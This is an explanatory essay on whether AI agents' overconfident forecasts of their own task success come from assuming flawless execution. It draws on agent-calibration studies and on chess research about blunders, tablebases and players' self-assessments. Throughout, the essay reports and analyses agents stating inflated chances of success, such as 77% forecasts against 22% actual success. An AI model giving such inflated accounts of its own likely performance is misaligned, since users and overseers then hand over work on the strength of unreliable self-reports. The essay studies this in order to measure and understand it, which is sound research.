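# Do AI agents forecast their own success as if they would execute flawlessly?

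## What a forecast of flawless execution would look like

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. A run is one complete attempt at a task, and the agent's success rate is the share of its runs that pass an outside test, such as a set of checks on a piece of software. The easiest way to estimate an agent's chance of success is to ask the model, and the probability it states is its forecast. These forecasts are usually too high, often by a wide margin. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents reviewed software changes that the same underlying model had written. Agents built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro put the chance of success at 77% on average, but 22% of the changes worked. The agents' overconfidence is the average forecast minus the success rate, which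 here is 55 percentage points.

One possible explanation is that the model judges the task as if every step will go right. The same idea came up earlier in a discussion of chess players. On a website for researchers on judgment and decision making, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked whether anyone had studied how well expert players judge the probability that White will win. He noted that chess players get at least as much good feedback as weather forecasters and racetrack bettors, but have no practice in expressing their judgments as probabilities. He guessed that very good players can reliably tell a "certainly lost" game from a "probably lost" one, but he knew of no evidence. *Calibration in chess*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, offered three conjectures in response to his question.

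The first conjecture is that players overstate their own chances. This can be tested without game results by asking both players for their probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. White's win is Black's loss, so if the players agreed, their two win probabilities would add up to the same total as their two loss probabilities. The conjecture predicts that the win total is larger. Suppose White answers 60% win, 20% draw and 20% loss, and Black answers 50%, 20% and 30%. The wins add up to 110% and the losses to 50%, so at least one player is too optimistic, whatever the result of the game.

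The second conjecture is that players are overconfident in the ordinary way, so events they call 90% likely happen perhaps 75% of the time. The third, which would partly explain the other two, is that players, like everyone else, tend to state probabilities for "the well-fought game of the player's imagination" instead of the actual game. A player who announces a 99% chance of winning but wins only 90% of such games can blame each loss on a blunder that "wasn't supposed to happen" and so should not count.

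A commenter on the post remarked that Garry Kasparov could probably beat a weak enough opponent from a position that would be hopeless for him against a typical computer program. The chance of winning depends on the two players as well as the position. A chess engine's evaluation can be independent of the players, because the minimax value of a position is the result under perfect play by both sides.

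The post offered no data, but there is some for people outside chess. Tanner and Carlson (2009), in *Unrealistically Optimistic Consumers*, asked people how often they would exercise next week and how often they would do so in an ideal world. The answers did not differ, so people asked for a plain prediction seem to have given the ideal one. A Duke University release on the work, *Second, more realistic estimate can reduce planning and purchasing errors* (2009), reports that participants planned 4.48 exercise sessions over two weeks and later reported 3.38. People who answered the ideal-world question first then gave a lower, more realistic answer to the plain one. Tanner's 2008 dissertation, also titled *Unrealistically Optimistic Consumers*, had found this in ten studies, and these later answers also predicted behavior better. The planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how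 long their own projects will take, may have a similar cause.

### Plan and execution

Carried over to agents, the ideal-game conjecture becomes the flawless-execution hypothesis: the forecast gives the chance of success if the agent carried out every step correctly, and leaves out the forecaster's own error rate. To see what this implies, split the chance of success S into two factors:

S = F × R

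F is the chance that the agent has a workable plan. R is the chance that it carries the plan through, given that the plan is workable. An agent that assumes it will execute flawlessly forecasts F instead of S, its actual chance of success.

Suppose an agent with F = 0.9 attempts a task of 50 steps and gets each step right 98% of the time. If one error ruins the run, R = 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36, and S = 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.33. The agent's forecast of 90% is 57 points too high, even though it judged its plan perfectly. If the agent repairs half of its errors, the effective error rate per step falls to 1%, R rises to 0.61 and S to 0.54, and the same forecast is 36 points too high.

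Multiplying a fixed per-step accuracy by itself is a simplification. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note that at 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a run without errors drops below one half at 69 steps. They treat this formula only as a baseline, since an agent can recover from an error and still succeed, and errors may depend on one another. In their own illustration, a clean run has a 3% chance at each step of becoming contaminated by an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance at each step of failing permanently. Without recovery, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If contaminated runs also have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about six in ten survive. A forecaster who ignores execution therefore overlooks both how often the agent makes errors and how often it recovers, and recovery can matter as much as the errors.

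Real agents often do worse than the baseline. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), average success across 23,392 runs by ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. For most models, success fell more from short to medium tasks than a constant error rate would produce, which fits with agents persisting in their mistakes.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether execution errors alone can make a run fail. It defines planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out, which is the same division as F and R. The model gets a dictionary that assigns whole numbers to common words. Each turn, it is given a word and must look up the number and add it to a running total. The researchers supply both the plan and the knowledge, so F is 1 by design. All but the two smallest models got the first step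 almost always right. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. Accuracy per step also fell as the run went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reason before answering, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Failures can therefore come entirely from R, but how much R lowers success depends heavily on the model and how it is run.

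Evidence from less artificial tasks is mixed. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) measured planning and execution separately for small models on 104 live-website tasks and found that execution was the main bottleneck. By contrast, Wang and colleagues used Claude to trace the origin of the fault in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 35 of them, restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the fault would have been enough to recover. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated. Many real failures therefore belong to F.

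If the example is reversed, so that F is 0.36 and R is 0.9, the chance of success is 0.32, practically what it was before. If the agent again says 90%, it is overconfident by 58 points instead of 57. But a forecast that assumed flawless execution would now be 36%, close to the truth, so an agent that says 90% has misjudged its plan. The average gap between forecast and outcome is nearly the same in both cases, so we can't identify the cause of the overconfidence from it.

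### How to score a forecast

Researchers therefore use several measures, most of which they took from work on simple questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early Anthropic study whose approach later work followed, examined two probabilities. P(True) is the probability a model gives that a particular proposed answer is correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability it gives that it will answer a question correctly, with no particular answer in view. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, meaning that about 70% of the answers to which they gave a 70% probability were right. Models trained to state P(IK) also did well on the kinds of question they had trained on, but they were less well calibrated on new kinds.

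A model that predicts its own successes may have learned only how hard questions are in general, and nothing about itself. A footnote in that paper raises this doubt, which still applies to agents. The researchers tested for this in part by comparing two models of similar ability with different training data, and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own knowledge than the other's.

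Kaddour and colleagues extended P(IK) to agents as P(IS), the "probability that I succeed". A trivia question has hardly any steps to get wrong, so R is close to 1 and F and S are nearly equal. A model that always reported F would therefore look well calibrated on trivia but badly overconfident on a 50-step task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, distinguish forecasts made before a task, which concern an ability, from forecasts made afterwards, which concern the finished work.

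Suppose an agent forecasts a 0.8 chance of success on each of ten tasks and succeeds at four. If its forecasts were well calibrated, it would have succeeded at eight. Its overconfidence is the forecast minus the success rate, 0.8 − 0.4, or 40 percentage points.

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts forecasts into groups of similar size, takes the distance between average forecast and success rate in each group, and averages these distances, weighting each group by its number of forecasts:

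ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |success rateₘ − average forecastₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of forecasts in group m and N is the total number of forecasts. All ten forecasts fall into one group, so the ECE is 0.40. In the ECE, forecasts that are too low do not cancel out forecasts that are too high, as they do in the overconfidence measure. The ECE depends slightly on how the forecasts are grouped. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of forecasts into ten groups, while others divide the scale into ten equal intervals.

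The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. In the example, each of the four successes contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each of the six failures contributes 0.8² = 0.64, which gives the agent a score of (0.16 + 3.84) / 10 = 0.40. The agent would have scored 0.25 by forecasting 0.5 for every task, and 0.24 by forecasting 0.4, its actual success rate.

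None of this helps a user decide which tasks to hand over. That requires discrimination, which researchers measure by the AUROC. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting one half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Identical forecasts for all ten tasks give 0.5, whether the forecast is 0.4 or 0.8. A forecaster who gives 0.95 to the four tasks that succeed and 0.7 to the six that fail scores 1.

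| Forecasts for ten tasks, four of which succeed | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every task | 40 points | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 for every task | 0 points | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 for the successes, 0.7 for the failures | 40 points | 0.44 | 0.30 | 1.0 |

By overconfidence and ECE, the last forecaster is no better than the agent, but its forecasts completely separate successes from failures. Recalibration, which corrects forecasts with a formula fitted to past outcomes and adds no new information about the task, makes that separation usable. Anyone with a record of the last forecaster's results could learn to read 0.95 as "will succeed" and 0.7 as "will fail". Recalibrating the agent that forecasts 0.8 every time can only change its forecast to 0.4 every time. A formula that keeps the forecasts in the same order doesn't change the AUROC.

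ECE can fall simply because the forecasts are lower overall. Kaddour and colleagues found that, with GPT-5.2-Codex, telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.30. Platt scaling, a standard recalibration that fits an S-shaped curve to past outcomes, cut it to 0.01 without improving the ability to tell good changes from bad ones.

AUROC can also mislead. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) uses repeated runs of the same tasks by the same agents. In the pooled data, more than 99.93% of the success-failure pairs used to compute AUROC compare runs from different tasks or agents. A predictor based only on each task's difficulty, with no information about the run, reached 0.945 but was at chance within a single task. A forecaster that reports F could similarly get a good AUROC by ranking tasks by how good its plans are,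 without any ability to predict its slips.

### What each explanation predicts

If agents are overconfident because they assume flawless execution, their overconfidence should grow with the number of steps when the steps are equally hard. In the example with F = 0.9 and no repairs, the forecast stays at 90% while success falls from 74% at 10 steps to 33% at 50 and 12% at 100. The gap widens from 16 points to 57 and then to 78.

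Equal difficulty is hard to arrange, though, because a ten-hour task differs from a ten-minute one in much more than length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curve of success against task length cannot rule out a risk of failure that rises within each task, however precisely one measures the curve. A cleaner design runs the same instance at two lengths and compares the first steps, which both versions share. In four such experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the shared steps, seemingly mostly because the longer version had longer lists in its prompt. So some of what looks like small errors accumulating may come from each step being harder in a longer task.

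Repeated runs offer a sharper prediction: the forecast should lie close to the best of several attempts. Suppose that for a given task the agent either has a workable plan in every run or lacks one in every run, while its slips fall at random. The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is then

F × (1 − (1 − R)ᵏ)

which climbs towards F as k grows. With F = 0.9 and R = 0.36 it is 81% for five runs and 89% for ten. A forecast of 90% is hopeless for one run and about right for the best of ten. In the reversed example, with F = 0.36 and R = 0.9, extra runs get stuck at 36%. The agreement between runs also differs: two runs both succeed 12% of the time in the first case and 29% in the second, although a single run succeeds about equally often. Zhao uses this kind of agreement to recover what the success curve hides. The contrast weakens if the agent draws up a fresh plan each time, because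 then extra runs make up for bad plans as well as for slips.

The hypothesis also implies that the gap between confidence and success should shrink after the run, when the agent can check its files for any slips it made. Results so far are mixed. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that average confidence halfway through long runs was 77%, against a success rate of 31%. By the final step calibration had improved, but confidence was still too high. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), which tests agents that act in a physical or simulated environment, models began by expecting near-complete success, lowered their estimates as they worked, and judged their success more accurately after the run. Yet seven of the eight models had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) late in the run than early on. A gap that persists after the run is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because an agent that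 cannot see its own errors will stay confident whatever caused its confidence at the start.

A rival explanation is that the agent misjudges what the task requires. For example, it plans a fix to one file, but tests that it cannot see or run also cover two others. If this explanation is right, task length should matter little, and overconfidence should be concentrated in tasks with unstated requirements. Further attempts would repeat the same misreading, so the forecast would be too high even for the best of ten attempts. Inspection would help little, because the agent would check its work against the same mistaken idea of the task. Giving it a full list of requirements should close much of the gap between forecast and actual success. Agents can misjudge what a task involves. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) describes a capable agent that spends several minutes re-reading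 a familiar project before a two-line change. But that agent overestimated the task, which on its own would make its forecasts too low.

Perhaps the model states a high number by default, and that number depends little on the task. If so, forecasts should hardly vary, AUROC should be near 0.5, and recalibration should remove most of the error without making the forecasts more useful. A good deal of evidence supports this. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) reports that models of that time stated their confidence in multiples of five, mostly between 80% and 100%. In experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before a run averaged 99%, which leaves almost no room for them to differ between tasks.

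Some newer models still report near-certain confidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested current models on reading charts. GPT-5.6-sol's average stated confidence was 97.9%, and it got 97.1% of the questions right. Gemini-3.1-Pro's was 97.8%, but it got only 84.3% right. Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6-sol, but its average stated confidence was only 89.3%, so if near-certainty is a default, it varies by developer.

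Models also fail a version of the adding-up test from the chess post. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked models for their confidence in each of four answers to a question, only one of which could be right. For the small model Gemma 3 (4B), the expected calibration error (ECE) of the stated percentages was 0.71. With one correct answer in four, an error that large is possible only if the four percentages add up to well over 100%. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. Answering these questions doesn't require a long series of steps, so an assumption of flawless execution cannot explain the excess confidence. On longer tasks, that assumption could at most add to overconfidence that is already there.

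A model that states higher figures may still have better information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work in which simple classifiers reading a model's internal activity separated right from wrong answers with AUROC scores of 0.6 to 0.8, on the same items where the model's stated confidence was near chance. A default in how the model reports confidence would produce this pattern. A model that forecasts as if it will make no mistakes might also produce it, if its internal activity still reflected the mistakes it was likely to make.

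The remaining rival explanation is that the model repeats how people describe such tasks in its training data. A programmer writing online might call a bug fix straightforward, and the model learns to sound equally confident. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes findings which suggest that models' stated confidence mimics the language of their training data. If so, forecasts should match how hard people say a task is, and a model's forecasts for itself should be much the same as its forecasts for any other AI system. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested the second prediction on behavior such as giving in to pushback or misusing a tool. Models' predictions about themselves, made after seeing the exact test items, correlated with their actual behavior at 0.24. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28.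 The study tested behavior under pressure rather than success at a task, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

A constant forecast of 95% also becomes more overconfident as tasks get longer, because the success rate falls and the forecast does not change. Overconfidence that grows with task length can therefore be evidence against the explanation that agents misjudge what tasks require, but it cannot distinguish an assumption of flawless execution from a high default forecast. Distinguishing them requires forecasts that fall when the plan is doubtful but hardly change when the plan is sound and the execution is long.

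A more direct test would use the two questions Tanner and Carlson asked people. One copy of an agent would estimate its chance of success if it makes no mistakes, and a fresh copy would simply estimate its chance of success. An agent that forecasts as if it will execute flawlessly would give the same figure for both, but so would one that gives a high figure by default. It would therefore help to ask one copy both questions, starting with the one that assumes no mistakes. If its second answer drops towards the true success rate, the model had some information about its own error rate and was leaving it out. If the answer stays at 95%, either the model had no such information or the question could not bring it out.

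## Chess: the value of a position and the chance that a real player wins

Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so every position has a definite result if both sides play perfectly from there: a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. That result is the position's minimax value. When it is White's turn, the position is won for White if at least one legal move leads to a position that is won for White, and won for Black if every legal move leads to a position that is won for Black. Otherwise, it is a draw.

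For most positions this calculation is far too long for any computer. For positions with few pieces, programmers have completed it by starting from finished games and working back one move at a time until every position has a value. The resulting list, called a tablebase, gives the exact minimax value of each position. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used a tablebase for positions with up to six pieces to study when people make mistakes.

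### What makes a mistake likely

The researchers call a move a blunder if it worsens the minimax value for the player who makes it, by turning a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They took every position with at most six pieces from about 200 million amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million international tournament games. They dropped positions in which the player to move was already lost, because no move can make those worse. This left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players.

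Stronger players blundered less. The study measured strength by Elo rating, a number calculated from a player's past results. Most amateurs are rated between 1000 and 2000, and the world's best are above 2500. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 0.91, which is the average result in real games, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

The difficulty of the position mattered more than the rating. Anderson and colleagues measured difficulty by the share of legal moves that are blunders, which is also the chance that a player who moved at random would blunder. If this share is β, a simple formula roughly matches the observed blunder rates:

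blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

Here c is how many times more likely a player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. The best-fitting value was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. When half of the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of 6% for amateurs and 1% for tournament players. When nine in ten are blunders, the rates rise to 38% and 8%.

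Among amateurs rated 1200 to 1800, the error rate rose more when the share of available moves that were blunders was 20 percentage points higher than when the players were rated 600 points lower. Players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions where 90% of the available moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were.

In games with three minutes per player, the blunder rate stayed nearly flat until a player had about ten seconds left, then rose steeply. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even in the same position, presumably because they thought longest when they didn't know what to do.

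To compare the three factors, Anderson and colleagues trained an algorithm to tell blunders from sound moves in a sample with equal numbers of both. It was right 75% of the time using only the difficulty of the position, 55% using only the players' ratings, and 53% using only the time left. Adding ratings and time to difficulty did not improve its accuracy. In another test, 720 visitors to chess forums saw pairs of positions and tried to pick the one in which White had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the algorithm.

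McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, found something similar for whole games, where no tablebase is available. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points, estimating that chance from how often people had won from positions with the same engine evaluation. Their best neural network classified 67.7% of cases correctly from the board alone, and 71.7% when it also had information such as the ratings and the clock.

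A forecaster who wants to allow for mistakes can therefore learn a lot from how many ways there are to go wrong in the task. Skill still matters over a whole game, because small differences per move add up, as they do over the steps of an agent's run.

Some errors also hurt a player's chances far more than others. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two copies of a chess engine play each other at a strength of about 1500 and let a much stronger engine choose some of White's moves. White's average score was about 0.51 without help, and it stayed there when the stronger engine chose one move at a random moment. The score rose to 0.71 when the stronger engine chose one move at a well-selected moment, and to 0.82 with two such moves. The example in the previous section leaves out this unevenness because it treats every step of a 50-step task as equally likely to ruin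 the run.

### A winning move that scores less than a drawing move

Minimax values don't measure how hard a position is to play. Anderson and colleagues point out that two moves can both keep a draw while one of them sets the opponent much harder problems. The two moves have the same tablebase value, but the one that sets harder problems will win more games.

The tablebase can even favor the move with the lower expected score. Suppose a player has to choose between two moves:

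- Move A wins by force, but only if the player then finds ten exact moves in a row. The player finds each with a probability of 90% and loses after any mistake.
- Move B leads to a theoretical draw. The opponent goes wrong 40% of the time and then loses, and the player never loses.

Move A has a minimax value of 1 point, a win, and move B has a minimax value of 0.5, a draw. But move A's expected score is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, while move B's is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Move B also wins more often, 40% of the time compared with 35%. Even against an opponent who never errs, move B would score 0.5, which is more than move A's expected score. Against the fallible opponent, move A would be the better choice only if the player found each exact move more than 96.5% of the time.

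A player who forecasts the ideal game, as the conjecture about chess players supposes, would predict a certain win after move A and be 65 points too high. After move B, the player would predict a draw and underestimate the expected score by 20 points.

The same distinction applies to any task that consists of a series of decisions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let V(s) be the value of situation s under the best possible policy, and W(s) its value under the policy that the player actually follows. When it is the player's turn,

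V(s) = maxₘ V(sₘ)

W(s) = Σₘ p(m) × W(sₘ)

where sₘ is the situation after move m and p(m) is the probability that the player chooses it. V assumes the best move every time, while W averages over the moves the player really makes, including the bad ones. On the opponent's turn, V assumes the reply that is worst for the player, and W averages over the replies the opponent really makes.

In a game, the player's mistakes lower W and the opponent's mistakes raise it, so W can be lower or higher than V. In a task without an opponent, W cannot exceed V.

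### One evaluation, several probabilities

Outside the tablebases, players rely on chess engines, which estimate how good a position is. Traditionally, a score of +1.00 meant an advantage worth one pawn, or 100 centipawns. In Stockfish, a free engine far stronger than any human, +1.00 now means a 50% chance that the engine beats an equally strong copy of itself. At 0.00, both sides have the same chance of winning, but nearly all games end in a draw. Stockfish's developers note that the true probabilities depend on the opponent and the time control, and that a player in a worse position can still beat a weak opponent.

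The scale can also change when the engine's play does not. According to a log of Stockfish's development versions, NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), a developer refitted the model behind these probabilities to about two million games. A position that the engine had shown as +0.78 now appears as roughly +1.00, although the engine plays as before. The new model predicts draws in 98.7% of games at 0.00. At +1.00, the stronger side wins half the games and, by the model's constants, loses fewer than one in 10,000, so its expected score is 0.75.

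Lichess, a free chess website, converts the same evaluations into a figure for human players:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

This gives 59% at +1.00 and 75% at +3.00. *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022), by the formula's creator, explains that the data came from games played on the site in June 2022. Both players were rated at least 2300, and the games lasted at least eight minutes. Removing quick draws and some other games left 75,000 data points.

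Lichess describes the result as the chance of winning, but the formula has no term for draws. The two sides' percentages always add up to 100, with 50% each at 0.00. If these were chances of winning, no game between equals would ever end in a draw. It makes more sense to read the figure as an expected score. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, a Lichess post that compares the formula with some 4,500 grandmaster games, reads it this way.

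| Evaluation | Stockfish against itself: win / draw / loss | Stockfish against itself: expected score | Lichess formula, read as expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% / 98.7% / 0.7% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +1.00 | 50% / 50% / almost 0% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| +3.00 | almost 100% / almost 0% / almost 0% | 1.00 | 0.75 |

From a position evaluated at +1.00, engines have a higher expected score than people, even though the published percentage is lower for engines (50%) than for people (59%). The comparison is rough because Stockfish's scale has changed since Lichess fitted its formula.

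The two-move example shows how wrong such a conversion can be for a particular player. If both positions are in the tablebase, Stockfish displays about +200, its code for a known win, after move A and 0.00 after move B. The Lichess formula converts these to almost 100% for A and 50% for B, but the player's expected scores are 0.35 and 0.7.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who builds statistical models of human chess players, has studied how the relationship between a position's value and the expected score depends on who is playing. His *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018) plots results from more than 100,000 moves in games between players rated within ten points of 2000. As the position's value rises, the average score follows an S-shaped curve almost perfectly. For these players, an extra pawn is worth about 150 rating points, which means an expected score of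 about 0.70. The curve levels off at about 0.975 instead of 1 because players at this level sometimes fail to win even completely winning positions.

His figure of 0.70 for a one-pawn lead is higher than the 0.59 that Lichess gives for stronger players. This doesn't mean that weaker players score better from the same advantage, because each engine has its own scale. Regan notes that stretching or shrinking a program's evaluations in any way that preserves their order doesn't change its play.

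Regan's texts differ on how much the players' level matters. In *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), he writes that the curve "flattens only a little" when both players have lower ratings, although it shifts strongly when one player is much better than the other. Three years later, he treats the flattening as a serious problem, because an extra pawn matters little to a beginner but a great deal to Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. He keeps the later view in his University at Buffalo seminar notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025), where he asks, "whose win expectation will you use?" The creator of the Lichess formula also reports refitting it by rating group, because stronger players are better at converting winning positions. The curve is therefore fairly certain to be flatter for weaker players, but how much flatter is less certain.

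A reply under *Depth of Satisficing* offers a little evidence that mistakes cause the difference between people and engines. In human games, players in positions of the same value score two to three percentage points less when it is their turn than when it is their opponent's, probably because the player to move has the first chance to blunder. This disadvantage disappears in games between computers.

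### Equal positions with unequal results

A single curve assigns the same expected score to every position with the same evaluation. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) tested this assumption on 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish rates as equal to within a tenth of a pawn. The positions occurred 16.1 million times in a sample of Lichess games from October 2025. For each position, Park compared White's average score with the score predicted from the players' ratings.

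The results favored White in some positions and Black in others. The imbalance was usually small, with a median of about two percentage points of White's score. In 71 positions the imbalance was at least five percentage points, about what a 50-point rating advantage would bring, and in four it was more than ten. Some of the positions with large imbalances are sharp and tactical, but others are quiet.

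With so many positions, some would lean by chance. Park therefore split the players' accounts at random into two groups and measured each position's lean separately in each group's games. The lean in one group predicted the lean in the other with a slope of 0.69, where 1 would mean that the lean carried over fully and 0 would mean that it was noise. Noise in the measurements can explain why the slope was below 1. Park compared positions from the same opening, so the result cannot be explained by some openings favoring White in general. When Park shuffled the positions within each opening 1,000 times, no shuffle produced a slope as high.

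The pattern also held separately in fast and somewhat slower games. A second engine also rated 1,660 of the 1,661 positions as roughly equal. Small differences between Stockfish's evaluations accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the leans within openings. In games from June 2026, eight months later, the same positions leaned the same way, with a slope of 0.90. Among accounts that had not appeared in the October games, the slope was 1.01.

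The players on the worse side also thought longer. In the positions with the largest leans, they took about 4.2 seconds to move, after adjustment for the type of game, while the players on the better side took 2.5 seconds. In comparable positions without much of a lean, players took 3.2 seconds.

One side of these positions may be harder to play, or the players who choose these lines may know them unusually well. Players on the side that does better moved faster than people do in neutral positions, as they would if they had prepared the opening at home. Park cannot separate the two explanations with the existing data, and a planned follow-up experiment will assign positions to players at random. In either case, the engine's evaluation leaves out something that affects the result, though in a typical position of this kind 50% is only about two points off.

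Differences are larger once one side has an advantage. Keren compared how White did from positions where White had a given expected score, first when Stockfish played itself at a strength setting of 1500 and then when people rated 1500 to 1520 on Lichess played each other.

| White's expected score in the position | People, from move 15 | Engines, from move 15 | Gap at move 15 | People, from move 30 | Engines, from move 30 | Gap at move 30 |
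|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.17 |

People did worse in every row, by 0.08 on average, and the gap was widest for large advantages late in the game. Keren attributes this to calculation errors and time pressure. A forecast equal to the expected score of 0.75 would have been 17 points too high at move 15 and 11 points too high at move 30.

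The comparison has two weaknesses. Ratings from different groups of players are hard to compare, so the engine at 1500 may be stronger than a person rated 1500 on Lichess. Also, the expected scores were fitted to engine games, but the engines' own results do not match them well either. At move 15, the engines scored only 0.67 from positions with an expected score of 0.75. The difference between engines and people is therefore more informative than the difference between either group and the expected score.

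### What carries over to agents

An agent's forecast, like a chess engine's evaluation, is meaningful only if we know what level of skill it is based on. If the forecasts reflect the skill of a much stronger player, they will be too high, in the same way as the figures that Keren's human players failed to reach.

The Lichess formula recalibrates an engine's evaluation with a curve fitted to the results of real players. This removes much of the overestimate at +3.00, where engines score almost 1 and the players whose games were used to fit the curve score about 0.75. But the curve gives 50% for every position at 0.00, including those in which Park found a ten-point lean toward one side. It also fits only similar players. A curve fitted to one model's forecasts may likewise be wrong for a stronger or weaker model.

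Many agents have no opponent whose blunders could help them. An agent repairing software, for example, can recover from a poor position only by fixing its own mistakes or through luck. The value under the best possible policy is then an upper limit on the agent's real chance of success. A forecast that assumes perfect play therefore can't be too low for an agent working alone, though it can be in chess, as after move B.

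Perfect play is also a more generous assumption than flawless execution. The best possible policy succeeds at every feasible task, so a forecaster who assumed that policy would forecast 100% for each one. Under the flawless-execution hypothesis, the agent assumes only that it will carry out its own plan correctly, and that plan may be bad. In the earlier example of a 50-step task, the chance of success is 100% for the best policy if the task is feasible, 90% for the agent's plan carried out without error, and 33% for the agent itself.

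Chess data cannot separate the last two figures, because deciding on a move and making it are practically the same act in chess. A player who loses after move A may have misjudged the position from the start or may have overlooked something on the seventh move. The tablebase shows only that the move was wrong. The chess results therefore support the general point that the value of a situation differs from a real player's chances, but they are not evidence that agents leave their own execution errors out of their forecasts.

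Anderson and colleagues could use a tablebase to remove every position in which the player was already lost. No tablebase exists for the tasks that agents do, and researchers often cannot tell whether a task was feasible with the information and tools the agent had. Suppose that success is decided by hidden tests, which the agent cannot see or run, and that in 20% of tasks these tests require something no one could infer from the instructions. An agent that planned and worked flawlessly, and forecast 100% each time, would be overconfident by 20 points without having made any execution errors.

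One successful run shows that a task is feasible, as does a solution by a human programmer with the same information and tools, but a task may still be feasible after ten failed runs. Researchers also can't look up which step turned a sound attempt into a lost one, as they can for moves in a chess endgame with six pieces.

Agents are easier to study than chess players in one respect, because researchers can start an agent many times from the same point with no memory of earlier attempts. A person who meets the same position again remembers the last game. The success rate over the agent's repeated runs estimates W for that task, and researchers can compare it with the agent's forecast even when they do not know V.

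## People and language models predicting their own results in contests

The chess studies described so far measured how well people play, not how well they expect to play. Tournament players are a good group to ask about their expectations because their official ratings are public, change after every tournament and predict results accurately, so a lack of feedback can't explain any overconfidence. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,388 tournament players from 22 countries, aged 5 to 88, who had played in tournaments for an average of 18.8 years.

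### Players who think their rating is too low

In the questionnaire, players gave their current rating and the rating they thought would reflect their true ability. They also predicted the results of imaginary ten-game matches against opponents with various ratings. Young (2025), summarizing the study for the British Psychological Society, writes that players generally knew their ratings. About 29% thought their rating was accurate, 14% thought it was too high, and the remaining 57% thought it was too low. On average, players thought their true ability was 89 Elo points above their official rating.

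By the Elo formula, a player rated 89 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.63 per game. Players made similar predictions for the imaginary matches. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, those with average ratings expected to win six games in ten against an opponent with the same rating, and weaker players expected to win more. If two equal players each expect 6.3 points from a ten-game match, their expectations total 12.6 points, but only ten are available. Chess players therefore fail the adding-up test, as was guessed in the blog post on chess.

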